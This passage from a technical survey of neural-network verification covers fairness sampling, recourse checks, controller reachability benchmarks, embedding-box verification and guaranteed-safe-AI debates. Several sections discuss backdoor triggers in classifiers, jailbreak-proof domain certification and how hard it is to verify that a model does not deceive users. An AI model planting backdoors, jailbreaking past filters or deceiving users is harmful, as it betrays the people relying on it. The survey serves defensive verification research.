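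The number of samples needed depends on how close the rates are to the limit, and the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. For the hiring network, a standard statistical bound requires about 220,000 samples of each gender to reach the same certainty. Halving the distance to the limit would quadruple that number, and if the ratio were exactly 80 per cent, VeriFair might never stop. VeriFair also uses the results so far to determine when to stop, so it could stop when the results look good only by chance. To account for this, Bastani and colleagues use an inequality that remains valid whenever the sampling ends.

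A sampling result does not show why a violation occurs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the samples to build a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each transition. The states can include the status of hidden units, so a developer can see which units contribute most to a gap between groups. The paper's worked example reports 2,850 samples for an accuracy of 0.005, but its formula requires tens of thousands at that setting, so a developer should recalculate the number.

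All of these guarantees depend on the accuracy of the population model. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes a hypothetical official model, published by a government agency and based for instance on census data, against which every employer would have to test its software. A lender's applicants may differ from the census population, however, and may change after an advertising campaign. The proof then no longer applies, even though the network is unchanged.

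### Rules with "for every" and "there exists"

Suppose the employer promises that every refused applicant can win acceptance by gaining up to one point in a new interview, up to one year of experience, or both. Lawyers and researchers call such an option recourse. With f for the network's score and a for the change an applicant makes, the rule is

for every x with f(x) ≤ 0, there exists an allowed a with f(x + a) > 0.

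A violation is an applicant x for whom f(x) ≤ 0 and f(x + a) ≤ 0 for every allowed a. A satisfiability query cannot express "for every allowed a", because the solver chooses values for all the unknowns. If the developer makes a another unknown, the solver can return a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience who is still refused after gaining a year. This is not a violation, because he would score 0.6 and be accepted if he gained an interview point instead.

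The developer can write out every change here because there are only three. The formula then contains four copies of the network, one for the applicant's current attributes and one for each change, and requires all four to refuse the applicant. The solver returns SAT because two men, both with an interview score of 1 and with four and five years of experience, have no recourse. Every refused woman has recourse. With ten possible values for each of six attributes, the same formula would need a million copies of the network, and with fractional values it would need infinitely many.

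Sometimes the developer can guess a change that works for everyone. The rule "one more interview point is always enough" has no "there exists", so a single query with two copies of the network can decide it. One more point is enough for eight of the ten refused profiles. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) describes a similar approach for ordinary programs, in which a strategy replaces "there exists". This approach takes less computation but is incomplete, because the original "there exists" rule may hold even when the chosen strategy fails.

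*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVer, a tool for linear classifiers that searches for the largest box of applicants in which nobody has recourse. If no such box exists, everyone has recourse. ReVer accepts realistic limits on what people can change, such as requiring a longer account history to come with a higher age. The search contains a "for every" inside a "there exists", since it looks for a box in which every allowed change by every applicant fails.

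ReVer removes the inner "for every" with Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that multipliers like those in Marabou's proof certificates exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. "No change works for anyone in this box" becomes "there exist multipliers that prove it", so a single optimisation can search for both the box and the multipliers. The drawback is that this optimisation multiplies two sets of unknowns, the limits of the box and the multipliers. ReVer solved it within seconds on real datasets, but the step requires a linear classifier. For a ReLU network, the multipliers would have to cover every combination of on and off units.

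*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) checks individual records, which is easier but can miss people who are not in the data. Lawless and colleagues cite a British liver-allocation model that kept all young patients from receiving a transplant, however ill they were.

### How much harder the extra quantifier is

Backdoors lead to the same difficulty in the opposite order. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until someone adds a small trigger, such as a particular sticker, and then gives the attacker's chosen label whatever else the image shows. The developer wants to know whether one trigger works on every image. For a patch of four black-or-white pixels, 16 ordinary queries cover every possible trigger. A patch of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible triggers, which is too many to check one at a time.

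Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Wurm proves that no program can detect triggers in general with a number of ordinary robustness queries that grows only polynomially, even if a perfect verifier answers each query instantly. The proof covers triggers whose values come from a fixed list, such as pixel levels. Whether triggers with arbitrary real values are equally hard to detect is an open question.

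Rules of this kind are still decidable for ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) translates any specification with "for every" and "there exists" into a formula in linear real arithmetic and gives a procedure for deciding whether that formula is true. This shows that the rules can be checked in principle, but it doesn't indicate how long a check would take.

Some rules that contain "there exists" can be rewritten without it. For example, one rule in the lecture notes says that for every list of numbers, there exists an output that the network gives for every reordering of the list. Because a network gives only one output for each input, a developer can instead require the outputs for any two orderings of the list to be equal, which is an ordinary relational rule.

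### Behaviour over time

A cruise-control network that chooses a car's acceleration ten times a second makes 50 decisions in five seconds, and each decision changes the speed and distance the network receives next. The rule "the car never gets too close" therefore depends on both the network and the car's motion. A formula for that rule over five seconds would need 50 copies of the network, joined by the equations of motion.

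Reachability analysis avoids that formula by following a set of states forward in time. It starts with every position and speed the car might have, computes a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the rule holds for the period covered.

Approximation errors accumulate over repeated steps. For example, suppose a system's state x starts between −1 and 1, and a controller subtracts half of x at each step. The true range halves each time and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. A program that stores only intervals doesn't record that the correction depends on x. It subtracts the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 from the interval from −1 to 1, gets −1.5 to 1.5, and reaches a range of about ±58 after ten steps. Practical tools therefore track the dependence, as PyRAT does with zonotopes.

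*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the results of three of the tools on some of these benchmarks, with the time for each proof.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | not proved |
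| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 s | 14 min |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | undecided | no result listed | undecided |

The navigation rows show how much the training method can reduce CORA's running time. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with standard training.

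These controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025. They attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other craft. The starting states probably add to the difficulty. The fastest permitted starting speed is about 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the start can be as low as 0.403, so even a small overestimate of the speed crosses it. JuliaReach did prove the rule when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

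Each proof also depends on the model of the surroundings. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the rule should hold for any acceleration the pilot picks within the advisory, but the tools checked only two kinds of pilot, one who always picks the middle value and one who always moves towards the other aircraft. From one starting descent rate, only the first of these two is safe. A proof for both would still not cover pilots who vary their choices. The result can also depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the single-pendulum rule for a controller that acts at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation under the assumption that the controller reacts continuously.

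The cruise-control proof says nothing about the sixth second. For guarantees without a time limit, a developer needs a stability or safety certificate instead.

### Images from a generator

No formula defines the inputs covered by a rule such as "recognises every pedestrian". An image generator like the one in the taxiing benchmark can define them instead. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, and the rule covers every image the generator can produce from a given range of input numbers.

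The competition benchmark on distribution shifts, which Ladner and colleagues describe, works this way with handwritten digits. The generator takes a digit and a code for how far to slant it, and the classifier must recognise every slanted version produced by a given range of codes. Slanting changes the values of many pixels by large amounts, so an ordinary limit on the change per pixel would either exclude most slanted digits or include a lot of noise.

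The developer now has to trust the generator to produce all the realistic images and no others. If some codes produce a smudge or a different digit, the verifier may report a violation that no real image would cause. In another benchmark, cGAN, a generator produces an image for a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A proof shows that the two distances agree, but they would also agree if both networks had learned the same wrong appearance for 30 metres.

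*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) also uses extra networks to define input and output sets, but builds them from standard components so that they match the intended conditions exactly. This removes the need to trust the extra networks, but only when someone can state the conditions.

Measurements can sometimes replace the learned generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes when a camera moves. These scans are much easier to check than a generator. But the benchmark covers tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and its specifications let each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest value.

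### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark therefore works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a sentence. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot should recognise and answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where bad advice could do harm.

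For each relevant sentence, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They embedded all of them in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The classifier has 128 hidden units and 4,226 parameters, a size that current tools can easily handle. The benchmark contains 1,080 boxes, and the verifier has 20 seconds for each.

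Most of a 30-dimensional box is far from its centre. A ball that touches every side of a 30-dimensional cube fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, and the rest lies towards the cube's billion or so corners. Most of that space may contain no sentence's embedding. The verifier still has to prove the rule there, and it may fail because of a point that no text can produce.

A box can also miss real paraphrases, because a new sentence falls outside if even one of its 30 numbers is out of range. Suppose the box is built from 20 variants and each number varies independently. The chance that another variant falls within the range is 19/21 for one number and (19/21)³⁰, or about 5 per cent, for all 30. With 100 variants, the chance for all 30 rises to 55 per cent. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. *NLP Verification* (2024) proposes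 measuring the effect by generating new variants of the sentences and testing whether the verified regions cover them.

The proof does not cover the language model that computes the embedding. If the model places "Are you a robot?" close to a sentence with a different meaning, the classifier will provably treat both alike. Ladner and colleagues suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of a larger system, where the proof would cover only the filter's last step.

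### What researchers have proved about language models

Even small transformers are hard to verify, so results about language models either concern toy models or avoid analysing the weights.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. The researchers worked out how the models solve the task and used this to write shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs, and more faithful explanations of the models gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern. A short proof has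 to assume that all of these errors do as much damage as possible at once and that the damage compounds.

Full-sized models allow a different kind of proof that treats the model as a source of probabilities. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt and bounds the probability that the answer satisfies a given constraint, such as never containing a certain e-mail address. It uses branch and bound to search the tree of possible answers, extending them one word fragment at a time. It adds the probability of each finished answer that satisfies the constraint to the lower bound, and subtracts the probability of each partial answer that already breaks it from the upper bound. The method therefore requires a constraint that a program can check on an unfinished answer.

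*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) fixes the answer instead and covers all prompts. It adds a second, smaller model that has seen only text from the intended domain, such as customer support, and that ignores the prompt. Write L(y | x) for the main model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and G(y) for the small model's probability of y. The system releases y only if

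L(y | x) ≤ c·G(y),

and otherwise tries again, up to T times. Whatever the prompt, the probability of releasing y is then at most T·c·G(y). No jailbreak can get past this limit, because G(y) does not depend on what the user typed. But the limit applies to one exact text at a time. Instructions for making a weapon have countless wordings, and the total probability of all of them can be far larger than that of any one.

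Sampling, as in VeriFair, is possible for any model. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean 300 failures a day. The bound holds only if future users resemble those in the sample, which is untrue of anyone trying to cause a failure.

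All of these methods need a test that recognises a failure, and there is no agreed test for "does not deceive the user". A definition would probably have to mention what the model represents as true, what the user comes to believe, and whether the model produced the answer in order to cause that belief. Checking whether the answer is true is not enough, because a literally true answer can deceive by omission and a false one can be an honest mistake. A developer can verify a substitute, such as "the answer never uses these phrases to deny being an AI", but the proof then covers only those phrases.

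### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett, sets out the best-known proposal. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may also put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

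Under the proposal, an AI system could submit a plan or a program together with a proof, and a simple checker could reject anything without a valid proof. This doesn't require analysing billions of weights. The cruise-control benchmark is a small example of the three parts, with equations of motion as the world model and a minimum distance as the specification.

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification cannot deliver what its strongest advocates promise. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Engineers have good equations for a car, but for the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, the model would have to predict what happens inside human bodies, and someone would have to measure the starting conditions precisely enough for that prediction.

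Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that good world models are a bottleneck but points out that engineers already rely on imperfect ones, and that a model only has to cover what matters for safety in a particular use. Her answer is reasonable for power grids or aircraft, where the forbidden states can be measured, but weaker for a general assistant, whose possible effects include whatever users do with its advice.

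Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification soon enough to matter. That doubt has held up poorly, because tools written with AI, such as vibecheck and the verified proof checkers, already reduce the work involved in formal verification. They do less to address his main objection, because even with a faster prover, someone must still supply an accurate model of the world and a definition of harm.
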